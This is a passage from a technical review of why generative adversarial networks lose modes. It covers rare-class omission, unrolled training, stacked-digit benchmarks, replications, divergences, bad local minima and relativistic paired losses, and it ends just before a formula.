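A standard convolutional GAN produced the digits, and StyleGAN2, a stronger image generator, produced the photographs. Most of the rare classes in the smaller datasets shrank, but rarer classes did not consistently shrink more. Frogs almost disappeared, while four of the five rare digits exceeded their share of the training data despite being rarer than the frogs. Automatic classifiers counted the images, with error rates of 1.6% for digits and 6.2% for photographs, so some of the images counted as rare may be misclassified common ones.

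Showing rare images more often during training made the generator produce more of them. Schreurs and colleagues sampled training images in proportion to their ridge leverage scores, which are higher for images that few others resemble. With no other change to training, the number of generated frogs rose from 18 to 1,155. The network could therefore produce frogs, but it had produced few because they were rare in training. However, this method also changes the distribution that the generator is trained to match, so the result cannot show whether the frogs originally disappeared because of the order of play, noisy batches or the small penalty for losing them.

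Zhong and colleagues tested a much rarer class. They mixed 100 handwritten 1s with 60,000 images of clothing in ten equal classes. A GAN that matched these proportions would have produced about 1,500 images of 1s among 900,000. A classifier found only 13, and those did not look like 1s. Even their own method, which trains 30 generators in turn and doubles the weight of training images that the latest generator covers poorly, produced only 289.

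During that process, the weight of the 1s peaked at about 0.5% of the total, so Zhong and colleagues guessed that a single generator needed roughly that share to learn the digit. They trained another GAN with 300 1s and found that 1s made up 0.042% of its output, about a twelfth of the digit's share of the training data. This is consistent with a learning threshold, but two dataset sizes are not enough to establish one.

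In the clothing experiment, the GAN kept the common modes and lost a rare one, but it still produced all ten kinds of clothing in fairly even proportions. Goodfellow's mechanism, in which the generator sends every z to one top-scoring point, explains this loss poorly because it would have made most of the clothing disappear too.

### Objects missing from generated scenes

Real photographs have no predefined list of modes, but they contain recognisable objects. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 336 object classes, then compared the area of each class in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. In churches generated by Progressive GAN, people, cars and fences took up less area than in the real images. The generator left these objects out of the scene rather than drawing them badly.

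Rarity does not explain all of these omissions. A Wasserstein GAN trained on photographs of bedrooms produced too few beds, curtains and cushions, even though beds are common in such photographs. StyleGAN, trained on the same photographs, matched the real frequencies of all three but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The difference must therefore come from the networks or their training.

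Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can omit classes that are too hard to generate. To test this, they searched for the closest reconstruction of a real photograph that the generator's later layers alone could produce. These layers can produce anything the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, neither can the whole generator. Large human figures and parts of fences disappeared from the reconstructions. If the search came close to the best possible reconstruction, the generator could not draw these objects, whatever score the discriminator would have given them.

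An object class is also not quite a mode, since one image can contain many objects. An image of a church without people may still belong to a common kind of church photograph.

### Minority groups in face data

In *Inclusive GAN*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) measured how well StyleGAN2 covered 40 labelled attributes in 30,000 CelebA faces. For each real face, they searched for the closest image the generator could make and measured the remaining error. Errors were larger for attributes that were rarer or whose faces varied more. A combined measure of rarity and variety had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the error, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

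The correlation fits the idea that density matters, because a group of varied faces is less dense than an equally large group of similar ones. But varied faces may also be harder to learn, so the correlation does not show how much rarity matters on its own.

Yu and colleagues also measured recall separately for four small subgroups. Recall measures how much of the variety in the real images the generator covers. The last column of the table shows recall after they added a training term that matches every real image to its nearest generated sample and pulls that sample closer to the image.

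| CelebA labels | Share of faces | Error | Recall | Recall with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bald | 2% | 0.301 | 0.461 | 0.666 |
| narrow eyes, heavy make-up | 4% | 0.272 | 0.543 | 0.632 |
| bags under eyes, high cheekbones, attractive | 4% | 0.263 | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| eyeglasses | 6% | 0.355 | 0.582 | 0.740 |

The two subgroups with a 4% share differ widely in recall. Faces with glasses are three times as common as bald ones but have the largest error of the four subgroups. Share alone therefore predicts coverage poorly. Matching improved recall for the three subgroups with the lowest recall, which supports Che and colleagues' argument that missing modes need their own gradients.

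Other GANs have kept minority groups at their original share. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets, on three sets of 12,000 faces. In each set, 20%, 50% or 80% of the faces were labelled Black and the rest white. Crowd workers then judged the perceived race of 1,000 generated faces from each model. The share judged Black was statistically indistinguishable from the training share in all three cases, and also for a model trained on FFHQ, a popular face dataset in which about 4% of the faces were labelled Black.

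These samples are too small to reveal slight losses. For a group with a 20% share, the margin of error in 1,000 images is about 2.5 percentage points. A loss as large as that of the CIFAR-10 frogs would still have been obvious. Maluleke and colleagues also cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues that instead found that popular GANs exaggerated imbalances in gender and skin tone.

The imbalance did grow when Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation, a common way to improve image quality after training. StyleGAN first converts z into an intermediate vector, and truncation moves that vector towards the average one, which makes the faces more typical. For the FFHQ model, moving the vector halfway to the average reduced the share of faces labelled Black from 4% to 0%. When most of the training faces were labelled Black, truncation increased their share. The FFHQ generator had learned to produce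 faces labelled Black, and they disappeared only because of truncation.

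## Experiments that strengthen the discriminator's reply

If modes disappear because the generator gets ahead of the discriminator, a better reply from the discriminator should bring them back. The obvious way to improve the reply is to train the discriminator for more steps between generator steps. Goodfellow saw no clear benefit from this, and developers never agreed on the right number of steps. Aiylam, Alam and Wang (2018), in *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, found that some papers recommend single alternating steps, while others recommend several discriminator steps on the grounds that the discriminator's job is harder. Others warn against a near-optimal discriminator because it can leave the generator without a gradient.

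Metz and colleagues instead let the generator's gradient take account of a reply that the discriminator has not yet made.

### How unrolling works

As before, θ is the generator's weights, φ is the discriminator's weights and η is the step size. One round of training with K unrolling steps goes as follows.

1. Start from the discriminator's current weights, φ₀ = φ, and simulate K training steps against the current generator: φ_{k+1} = φ_k + η ∇φ V(θ, φ_k).
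2. Evaluate the objective at the last simulated weights. This gives the surrogate objective, V_K(θ, φ) = V(θ, φ_K).
3. Move θ one step down the gradient of V_K, treating φ_K as something that depends on θ.
4. Discard the simulated weights and train the real discriminator for one ordinary step from φ.

The third step requires backpropagation through the simulated training. Each simulated step uses generated samples, so a small change in θ alters φ₁, which in turn alters φ₂, and so on up to φ_K. The effect builds up according to

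dφ_{k+1}/dθ = dφ_k/dθ + η[V_φθ + V_φφ · dφ_k/dθ]

It starts from zero, and the subscripts denote second derivatives of V at φ_k. In practice, software works backwards from V_K through the stored steps, as it does when training a recurrent network. Metz and colleagues unrolled Adam steps instead of plain gradient steps. They used the same batch of examples for all K steps and found that drawing a new batch for each step made no significant difference. The computation needed for each training step grows linearly with K.

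With K = 0, the surrogate is the ordinary objective. If K is very large and the simulated steps reach the discriminator's best reply, the surrogate becomes max_D V, which the generator minimises in the min-max order. Metz and colleagues unrolled only the discriminator because the maximum is the inner problem in that order. They noted that the same method could also simulate the generator's replies for the discriminator.

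Unlike unrolling, training the discriminator K times per generator step leaves the reaction term out of the generator's gradient. The real discriminator keeps all K steps of progress, whereas with unrolling it advances by only one step per round.

### Unrolling in two small games

The two quadratic games from earlier show what the surrogate does near a solution. In both, x minimises V and y maximises it. The first has a local minimax point at the origin:

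V = −x² + 5xy − y² = 5.25x² − (y − 2.5x)²

The best reply to x is y = 2.5x, and each simulated step multiplies the distance from it by 1 − 2η. The surrogate is therefore

V_K = 5.25x² − (1 − 2η)^(2K) · (y − 2.5x)²

As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and training x comes closer to minimising 5.25x², the objective's value after the best reply. In this example, unrolling moves training towards the min-max order, as intended.

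The second game has a local maximin point at the origin:

V = x² + 10xy + y² = (y + 5x)² − 24x²

The maximiser has no best reply in this game, because it can raise V without limit. Each simulated step multiplies y + 5x by 1 + 2η, so

V_K = (1 + 2η)^(2K) · (y + 5x)² − 24x²

If unrolling always favoured the min-max order, it should make this point less stable. The table gives the long-run factor by which the distance from the origin changes each round. Both players take simultaneous steps of 0.03, and the simulated steps are the same size. A factor below 1 means the players converge.

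| Game | The origin is | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x² + 5xy − y² | local minimax | 1.009 | 0.988 | 0.920 |
| x² + 10xy + y² | local maximin | 1.042 | 0.949 | 0.922 |

Unrolling stabilises both points. At K = 10, x overshoots in the second game, but it converges there too with smaller steps. The simulated steps follow the local slope instead of searching for the best reply, so the surrogate penalises x for any move that gives y a slope to climb. This damps rotation around either kind of solution. So even if unrolling improves a GAN, that does not prove that ordinary training had been following the max-min order.

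### The ring of Gaussians

Metz and colleagues first tested unrolling on two-dimensional data in eight equally common clusters, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2. Each cluster is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, and neighbouring centres are about 1.5 apart, so there are almost no data between them. The generator and discriminator were small networks that took alternating steps with the same learning rate.

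The standard GAN put significant probability on only one cluster at a time. It moved around the ring from cluster to cluster and never settled. With 10 unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread out and converged to all eight clusters.

The rotation closely resembles the best-reply cycle in the two-outcome example, and it fits Goodfellow's description of a generator that switches to other output whenever the discriminator learns to reject what it currently produces. But the generator left every cluster it visited, so the experiment doesn't show a fixed collapsed state.

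Metz and colleagues also tested the effect of a worse reply on the ring. They trained the generator against a group of five discriminators saved at different times, and varied the interval between them. Training became less stable as the interval grew, and at long intervals the generator's samples left the plotted region. They suggested that an old discriminator is accurate only where it was trained, so the generator can move to places where that discriminator's scores are wrong. This is good evidence that late replies do harm, but the samples moved away from the data, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's test with frozen discriminators, rather than gathering on the best-scoring cluster.

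Metz and colleagues also trained a deliberately mismatched pair of networks on MNIST, with a recurrent generator that drew each digit one column at a time and an ordinary convolutional discriminator. The generator collapsed and cycled through digit-like blobs without unrolling, but it appeared to cover the whole range of digits with 20 unrolling steps.

### Stacked digits

Modes are harder to count in images. Metz and colleagues adapted a benchmark from Che and colleagues, called stacked digits, that makes counting possible. Each image has a random MNIST digit in each of its red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A classifier reads the three digits, and a combination counts as covered if the generator produces it at least once. Metz and colleagues drew 25,600 images from each generator, so a perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times.

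Networks of ordinary size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, contrary to what Che and colleagues had found. Metz and colleagues therefore switched to smaller networks, with a discriminator a quarter or half the size of the generator. The table gives the average number of modes covered, with standard errors, and the divergence KL(p_G‖p_data) over the 1,000 combinations.

| Unrolling steps | Modes, quarter-size D | KL | Modes, half-size D | KL |
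|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 ± 20.7 | 5.99 | 628.0 ± 140.9 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 65.4 ± 34.8 | 5.91 | 523.6 ± 55.8 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 236.4 ± 63.3 | 4.67 | 732.0 ± 45.0 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 327.2 ± 74.7 | 4.66 | 817.4 ± 37.9 | 1.43 |

With the quarter-size discriminator, ten unrolling steps raised coverage more than tenfold, a difference of almost four standard errors. With the half-size discriminator, ten steps raised coverage from 628.0 to 817.4, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors, and a single step lowered the average.

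The mode counts also overstate how varied the generators' output is, because a mode counts even if it appears in only one of 25,600 images. The KL divergence is a stricter measure. The data are spread evenly over 1,000 modes, so if the divergence uses natural logarithms, the generator's output is as varied as an even spread over 1000·e^(−KL) modes. Between 0 and 10 steps, this number rises only from about 2.5 to 9.5 with the quarter-size discriminator, and from about 76 to 239 with the half-size one. Even with ten steps, most of the output was concentrated on a small part of the data.

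The size of the discriminator made more difference than unrolling did. The generator covered about twice as many modes with a half-size discriminator and no unrolling as with a quarter-size one and ten unrolling steps, and it covered them all with a larger one. Metz and colleagues suggested that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, because the simulated discriminator can respond to the generator's current errors. On that reading, the weak discriminators failed because their replies were poor, not only because they came late. The order of play alone would not explain why collapse disappears with a larger discriminator under the same training procedure.

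### Colours and photographs

A generator can also lose variety within a mode. To test for this, Metz and colleagues gave each MNIST digit a random colour drawn from a normal distribution, then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the colours of generated and real digits, where lower values are better.

| Size of both networks | 0 steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
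| quarter | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| half | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| full | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

At every network size, five steps improved the colours and one step made them worse. Metz and colleagues suspected that a single step introduces oscillation. Ten steps did no better than none for the smallest networks. Variety therefore did not rise steadily as the prediction of the reply improved, although the simplest version of the lateness account predicts that it would.

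The CIFAR-10 experiment used a standard convolutional GAN, trained five times for each number of steps. Samples from the different versions looked about equally good, so the experiment measured variety by how closely each generator could reconstruct training photographs. For each of 1,280 photographs, this meant searching for the input z whose image came closest to it. A large error suggests that the generator cannot produce anything like that photograph.

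| Unrolling steps | Mean squared error | Share of photographs reconstructed best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0231 ± 0.0024 | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0.0195 ± 0.0021 | 22.97% |
| 5 | 0.0200 ± 0.0023 | 15.31% |
| 10 | 0.0181 ± 0.0018 | 61.09% |

The standard GAN almost never gave the best reconstruction, and ten steps gave it most often. The average errors differ much less clearly, because the uncertainty is about half the gap between 0 and 10 steps. Increasing K also brought the distances between random pairs of generated images, which were too small for the standard GAN, closer to those between real photographs.

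### Testing the reaction term

Unrolling evaluates the generator's gradient against a discriminator that has taken K more steps, and it also adds the reaction term. Metz and colleagues attributed collapse to the absence of the reaction term, so the most informative experiment in their paper is one that separates the two changes.

Another experiment on the ring blocked backpropagation through the simulated steps. The generator still trained against the more advanced discriminator, but its gradient left out the reaction term, as if that discriminator were fixed. Training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the term.

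Metz and colleagues suspected that the problem was so easy that the discriminator almost reached its optimum before every generator step. By Danskin's theorem, the reaction term is then close to zero. To keep the discriminator further from its optimum, they repeated the comparison with five generator steps for each discriminator step. Training now needed 5 unrolling steps with the reaction term and 10 without it.

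| Generator steps per discriminator step | Unrolling steps needed, with the term | Without the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

The reaction term therefore helps when the discriminator lags, but it is not essential even then, since ten simulated steps without it worked as well as five with it. This counts against the idea that a generator must collapse whenever its gradient holds the discriminator fixed. On the ring, the outcome depended most on how close the discriminator came to its best reply before the generator moved, which supports the lateness account. The ring is only one small problem, though, and nobody in this line of work appears to have repeated the comparison on images.

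### Independent tests of unrolling

*VEEGAN* (2017) introduces a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to noise, and compares it with unrolling. The comparison uses five unrolling steps, the number suggested in the reference implementation, and averages results over five runs. A generated point counts as good if it lies within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster centre, or within ten for the 1,200-dimensional data.

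| Data | Measure | Standard GAN | Unrolled GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring | clusters covered, of 8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| ring | good samples | 99.3% | 35.6% |
| grid | clusters covered, of 25 | 3.3 | 23.6 |
| grid | good samples | 0.5% | 16% |
| clusters in 1,200 dimensions | clusters covered, of 10 | 1.6 | 0 |
| stacked digits | modes covered, of 1,000 | 99 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | reconstruction error | 0.0084 | 0.013 |

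On the ring, unrolling again kept the generator from collapsing to a single cluster, but almost two thirds of the generator's points fell outside the clusters, so it had covered them partly by scattering its output. On stacked digits and CIFAR-10, the direction of the original results reversed. Unrolling was also a few orders of magnitude slower, far more than if training time grew linearly with the five unrolling steps. The reversal shows that the benefit is not robust, though it may reflect different networks and settings, since these experiments used a standard discriminator and did not search for the best number of steps.

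*PacGAN* (2017) reports a closer replication on stacked digits, using the original experiment's architectures, 50 runs and five times as much training. Without unrolling, the GAN covered 78.5 modes with a quarter-size discriminator and 487.7 with a half-size one. Both figures are within two standard errors of the originals, 30.6 and 628.0. *PacGAN* copies its unrolled results from Metz and colleagues, so it replicates only the results without unrolling. The published gain from ten unrolling steps looks clear against the new baselines for both discriminators, although the training times differ.

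Packing, the paper's own remedy, has the discriminator classify several samples together, all real or all generated, which makes a lack of variety easy to detect. It does not change the order of play. Packing two to four samples raised coverage to between 484.5 and 667.4 modes with the quarter-size discriminator, and to between 820.2 and 866.6 with the half-size one. These results are at least as good as those from ten unrolling steps, and much better for the smaller discriminator.

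Another experiment in *PacGAN* follows the stacked-digits test in *VEEGAN* and updates the generator twice for each discriminator update. The standard GAN covered 78.9 modes, but the packed versions covered all 1,000 in each of ten runs. A generator that takes more steps than its discriminator can therefore still learn every mode, as long as the discriminator's score reflects variety.

The standard GAN's results on the ring also vary between papers. In *PacGAN* it covered 6.3 of the eight clusters on average, and 98.2% of its samples were good. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues and in *VEEGAN*, it covered only one cluster at a time. All three used ordinary gradient training, so the order of play can't account for the difference.

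Stable training also does not guarantee full coverage. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) tests a small modern network on stacked digits. Training with the classic GAN loss failed when the gradient penalty applied only to real images. Adding a second penalty on generated images damped the dynamics and made training stable, but the generator still covered only 693 modes. With the same two penalties and a relativistic loss, which scores real and generated images against each other in pairs, the generator covered every mode.

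### Other ways to anticipate the reply

*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) replaces the simulated steps with a penalty. The generator minimises

V(θ, φ) + η‖∇φ V(θ, φ)‖²

The second term is large when the discriminator has a steep slope to climb, that is, when it could easily exploit the generator's present output. The penalty is closely related to one unrolling step. For small η,

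V(θ, φ + η∇φV) ≈ V(θ, φ) + η‖∇φV‖²

The penalty allows a larger η than unrolling does because it does not update the discriminator. In unrolling, η is the discriminator's step size, typically about 0.0001, and a much larger value would make the simulation too coarse. A single simulated step therefore captures very little of the discriminator's response.

On the ring, with the same networks as Metz and colleagues, the penalised generator quickly spread over all the clusters, whereas the generator with ten unrolling steps first explored a few and then redistributed its output. The paper reports similar results on stacked digits, but shows them as pictures without counting modes. Like unrolling, the penalty cannot distinguish between the two orders of play, because it vanishes wherever the discriminator's gradient is zero, which is true at local maximin points as well as local minimax points.

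*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) goes further and computes the reaction to a fully optimised reply. A Stackelberg game is one in which a leader commits first and a follower replies, so the min-max order is a Stackelberg game with the generator as leader. Near a best reply, the discriminator's gradient stays at zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives the change in the reply, and the generator's gradient becomes

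dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ − V_θφ V_φφ⁻¹ ∂V/∂φ

This avoids simulated steps but requires solving a linear system as large as the discriminator. The paper adds a regularising term to keep that system well behaved and gives the discriminator a faster learning schedule than the generator.

The method was tested on another ring of eight clusters with the non-saturating loss. Ordinary simultaneous training cycled and performed badly until its learning rates had decayed, while the new method converged quickly at rates that had destabilised ordinary training. The clusters have a stated variance of 0.3 on a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring clusters overlap almost completely, and the experiment tests cycling more than lost modes. A run on MNIST produced realistic digits, but the paper does not report how evenly they were distributed.

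More tellingly, ordinary training with simultaneous gradient steps and the original loss also converged to a good copy of the data on four well-separated clusters. The second derivatives at the end matched a local minimax point that was not a Nash equilibrium, because the generator was not at a minimum of its own loss. Some of the generator's eigenvalues were close to zero, so this classification is not certain. Still, the result is direct evidence that simultaneous training can end at a solution of the min-max order without unrolling. On the overlapping ring, simultaneous training appeared to end at a Nash equilibrium, which solves both orders locally.

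### An optimal discriminator for two bell curves

All these methods approximate the discriminator's best reply. The two-Gaussian model of Li and colleagues allows an exact one. All the bell curves in it have variance 1. If I is the region that the discriminator's two intervals mark as real, the objective is

L = 1 + ∫_I [p_data(x) − p_G(x)] dx

The discriminator's best reply marks exactly the points where the data are denser than the generator's output. The difference between two such mixtures changes sign at most three times, so two intervals are always enough to cover these points. Against this reply, L equals 1 plus the total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between the two densities. The generator then tries to reduce this distance, as the min-max order requires.

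The convergence theorem covers means that lie within a distance C of zero and start at least δ apart. With a suitable step size, the generator gets within total variation distance δ of the data. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/δ, but it can be very large if the means start far from their targets, because the slopes there are tiny.

L is neither convex nor smooth in the means, so the usual proofs for gradient descent don't apply. Li and colleagues showed that the slope has a minimum size away from the solution and changes by at most half of its size during one step, so each step must reduce the distance. The argument also needs the lemma that the generator's means stay apart, and another that they stay bounded. The difficulty begins with two bell curves, because simple gradient training always converges when the data and the generator each have only one.

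Li and colleagues also ran the simulations described earlier with five unrolling steps. Unrolling succeeded more often than ordinary gradient steps, but it still failed from many starting points.

Two equal bell curves of variance 1 form a single peak when their means are less than 2 apart. The true means in these simulations were 1 apart, so the data had only one mode in the strict sense. Collapse here means that the generator's two means merge, not that it loses a peak.

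### Discriminator collapse

Li and colleagues use the term "discriminator collapse" for the shrinking of an interval to zero width, described earlier. In one of their examples, the data are well separated, with true means at −2 and 2, and the generator's means are at −1 and 2.5. The discriminator's best reply marks everything to the left of about −1.50 and everything between about 0.66 and 2.24.

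Suppose that one of the discriminator's intervals starts at [−1, 0.2]. The generator's output is denser than the data throughout this interval. The slopes of L at the two ends are

∂L/∂(left end) = p_G(−1) − p_data(−1) = 0.077

∂L/∂(right end) = p_data(0.2) − p_G(0.2) = −0.054

A gradient step of size 0.3 moves the left end from −1 to −0.977 and the right end from 0.2 to 0.184. The interval should move left past −1.50, where it could raise L, but its left end moves right. If the generator stays fixed, further steps bring the two ends together, and the interval then adds nothing to the generator's gradient.

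Unrolling does little to prevent collapse, because its simulated steps follow the same slopes. In this example, both intervals eventually collapsed with or without unrolling. Li and colleagues also tried an objective that takes the absolute value of L. The optimal-discriminator dynamics stayed the same and gradient training succeeded more often, but intervals still collapsed and many runs failed.

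If only one interval survives in the model's damaged discriminator, the generator does best against it by placing both means at the interval's centre, and gradient steps pull both means in that direction. The generator then collapses for the reason Goodfellow gave, because it is replying to a discriminator that has a single best place for samples. This discriminator is in that position because it has lost the interval it needed for a better reply, not because it committed to an optimised move first, as a player would in the max-min order. If the second interval disappears too, the generator has no gradient and stops wherever it is.

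## Explanations that do not rest on the order of play

A generator could lose modes even if both players moved exactly as the theory assumes. Different researchers have blamed the divergence that training minimises, the path that samples must take between modes, the discriminator's limited view of the generator's output, and the discriminator's tendency to forget earlier samples. These explanations lead to predictions that Goodfellow's does not, and experiments have tested some of them.

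### Divergences that tolerate missing modes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(p_data‖p_G) averages over real data and becomes very large if the generator produces almost nothing where real examples are common. A generator that minimises it has to cover every mode, so researchers call this direction mode-covering. KL(p_G‖p_data) averages over generated samples. Researchers call it mode-seeking because it heavily penalises samples that fall where there are no data but only lightly penalises a missing mode.

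Goodfellow illustrated the difference by fitting a model that can produce only one bell curve to data from two. Suppose each curve supplies half the data, with means −3 and 3 and variance 1. The table compares two models.

| Model | KL(p_data‖p_G) | KL(p_G‖p_data) |
|---|---|---|
| one wide curve, mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| one narrow curve, mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Minimising the KL divergence in its mode-covering direction gives the wide curve, although that model puts many samples in the gap between the modes. Minimising it in the mode-seeking direction gives a model that fits one mode and ignores the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimises when the discriminator is optimal, is somewhat closer to the mode-seeking direction, so it seems a plausible cause of the missing modes.

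The non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), changes the divergence again. Let s be the discriminator's raw output and D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the resulting score. The slope with respect to s is −D for the original loss and −(1 − D) for the non-saturating one. The non-saturating loss therefore gives a sample that scores 0.01 a gradient 99 times as strong as the original loss does.

Arjovsky and Bottou showed that when the discriminator is optimal, this loss has the same gradient as KL(p_G‖p_data) − 2·JSD(p_data, p_G). The table gives the relevant quantities for a generator that produces only some of ten equally common digits, in equal proportions.

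| Digits drawn | KL(p_data‖p_G) | KL(p_G‖p_data) | 2·JSD | KL(p_G‖p_data) − 2·JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 2.303 | 1.051 | 1.251 |
| 5 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.431 | 0.262 |
| 9 | infinite | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four quantities are lowest when the generator draws every digit. The last three penalise a single missing digit very little, but none of them rewards a generator for dropping digits it could draw.

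Goodfellow pointed out that the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence favours as many modes as the model can produce, whereas GANs often produce fewer than their capacity allows.

Goodfellow's other evidence is less conclusive. He reported that GANs trained on an approximation of the mode-covering direction also kept only a few modes. The slope of their loss with respect to s is −D/(1 − D), which is about −0.01 for a sample that scores 0.01 and −99 for one that scores 0.99. Goodfellow noted that a very small number of samples then dominate the gradient, so training may have minimised the intended divergence poorly. The generator also learns only from the scores of samples it produces, so a missing digit can make KL(p_data‖p_G) infinite without giving any sample a gradient towards that digit.

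If the divergence were the main cause, changing it should restore the missing modes, which would not follow from Goodfellow's account. Changing it has not reliably restored them. The mode-covering GANs are one example, and another is a small Wasserstein GAN in *PacGAN* that covered an average of only 314.3 of the 1,000 stacked-digit modes. The divergence can still matter when the generator cannot fit all the data and must leave some out.

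### Collapsed generators in local minima

A better divergence may not help if samples cannot reach the missing modes. The idealised objective is convex in p_G, so it has no bad local minima, but this convexity argument assumes that probability can move directly from one mode to another. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) instead treats the generator's output as a finite set of points that must move through the space between modes.

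Their smallest example has two real points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated points, y₁ and y₂. The discriminator can be any continuous function and is always optimal for the current generated points, as in the min-max order. Their loss is half of V, so it ranges from −log 2 (about −0.693) to 0.

Suppose both generated points sit on x₁. The discriminator's best reply is to score x₁ at 1/3 and x₂ at 1, which gives

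¼[log(1/3) + log 1 + 2·log(2/3)] = −0.477

If one generated point now moves towards x₂, the discriminator can score it almost 0 anywhere along the way, and the loss rises to −0.347. The loss falls to −0.693 only when the point reaches x₂. Since the generator minimises this loss, the collapsed state is a strict local minimum, even though the discriminator is optimal at every position of the point.

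Sun and colleagues extended this to n distinct real points and n generated ones. If every generated point sits on a real point but at least two share the same one, the arrangement is a bad local minimum. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, which is 2 for n = 2 and almost 10 billion for n = 10. The theorem also covers two other common GAN losses, hinge and least-squares, and carries over to neural networks that are flexible enough.

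The barrier between modes can be low. Suppose 50 real points sit at each of two locations and all 100 generated points sit at the first. If one generated point leaves, the loss rises by only 0.002, then falls by 0.025 when the point reaches the second location. The barrier for a single point shrinks further as the number of points grows, which agrees with the convexity of the idealised objective. But the same weights produce all of a generator's samples, so many samples may have to move together, and the loss has no slope between the modes to guide them.

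This is why a perfect discriminator prevented collapse in the two-Gaussian model of Li and colleagues but does not prevent it here. Their wide Gaussians overlap, so a small shift in one of the generator's means changes the distance to the data smoothly, whereas isolated points give the generator no such gradient.

Sun and colleagues looked for these minima in real training. They sampled 100 real points from two clusters, around 0 and 4, and trained two small networks on the non-saturating loss, alternating ten steps for each. In one run the discriminator's loss repeatedly returned to about 0.48, which matches the collapsed state in the two-point example. At iteration 2,800 the generated points were near 0, and the discriminator scored the cluster around 0 at about 1/3 and the cluster around 4 at about 1, as an optimal discriminator would. Neither Goodfellow's account nor a discriminator that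 adapts too late explains this collapse, because the discriminator had already adapted to the generated points.

That generator eventually escaped. With narrower networks, the generator failed to recover both clusters within 5,000 iterations in two of five runs. With some other settings, the loss never reached 0.48, so the networks approached the collapsed state without settling there. Sun and colleagues stress that good starting weights, long training, wide networks and careful tuning can all hide the effect of bad minima.

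The landscape also affects which modes survive. Suppose a share α of the data lies in one cluster and the generator produces only that cluster. The loss is then

(α/2)·log(α/(1 + α)) + ½·log(1/(1 + α))

The loss is −0.561 at a cluster with two thirds of the data and −0.375 at the cluster with the other third. Both are local minima, but the one at the larger cluster is deeper, so Sun and colleagues expected GANs to have more trouble escaping it.

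Their experiments were consistent with this. When one cluster held two thirds of the data, the standard GAN collapsed, and the discriminator's loss ended at about 0.56, the value for a generator that keeps only the common cluster. They also trained GANs on handwritten 5s and 7s. With equal numbers of each, the standard GAN generated both about equally often, but when 7s outnumbered 5s by about four to one, it generated only 7s. In these cases, the GAN kept only the most probable mode because of a deep minimum in the min-max objective, which does not require the discriminator to move first.

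### Comparing real and generated samples in pairs

The standard loss scores each sample separately. A generated point only has to cross the boundary between real and fake, and it can do this near a real point that other generated points already cover. Sun and colleagues proposed comparing each generated point with a paired real point instead. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had already introduced such losses, called relativistic losses, in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018).

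The discriminator gives each sample a raw score f, and the paired loss is

(1/n) Σ log[1/(1 + e^(f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)))]

The discriminator maximises the loss by scoring real points above their generated partners, and the generator minimises it. In the two-point example, suppose y₁ and y₂ both sit on x₁. The first pair has equal scores and contributes log ½. The discriminator can raise f(x₂) without limit, so the second pair contributes almost nothing, and the average is −0.347. If y₂ then moves to x₂, the loss stays at −0.347 until it arrives and then falls to −0.693, so there is no barrier where the loss rises along the way.

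Sun and colleagues proved that this holds in general. From any arrangement, the generated points can follow a path to a perfect copy of the data without the paired loss ever rising. They add that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find this path. In the example, the loss is flat for most of the way.

The proof also keeps each generated point with the same partner, but training draws partners at random. Over many batches, a single discriminator is trained on the average over all possible pairs. The table includes this average for the two-point example.

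| Generated points | Standard loss | Fixed pairs | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on x₁ | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| one on x₁, the other on its way to x₂ | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| one on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Averaging restores the barrier, which at 0.173 is higher than the standard loss's 0.131. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain any success the paired loss has with random partners.

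The paired loss helped in experiments. On the two equal clusters, it escaped collapse about three times as fast as the standard loss, and with narrow networks it recovered both clusters in all five runs. It also reproduced the unequal clusters in the right proportions. On the unequal digits, 13 of 64 generated images were 5s, close to their share of the data.

The results on photographs were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the paired loss improved the FID of a plain convolutional GAN from 49.13 to 33.79. With spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, the gain shrank to less than one point. For a residual network with a quarter of the usual channels, the FID improved from 45.20 to 31.26. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the paired loss gave the plain GAN a slightly worse FID than the standard loss.

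Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a modern image generator, R3GAN, on the paired loss. They proved that this loss need not converge on its own and added two gradient penalties on the discriminator's raw score:

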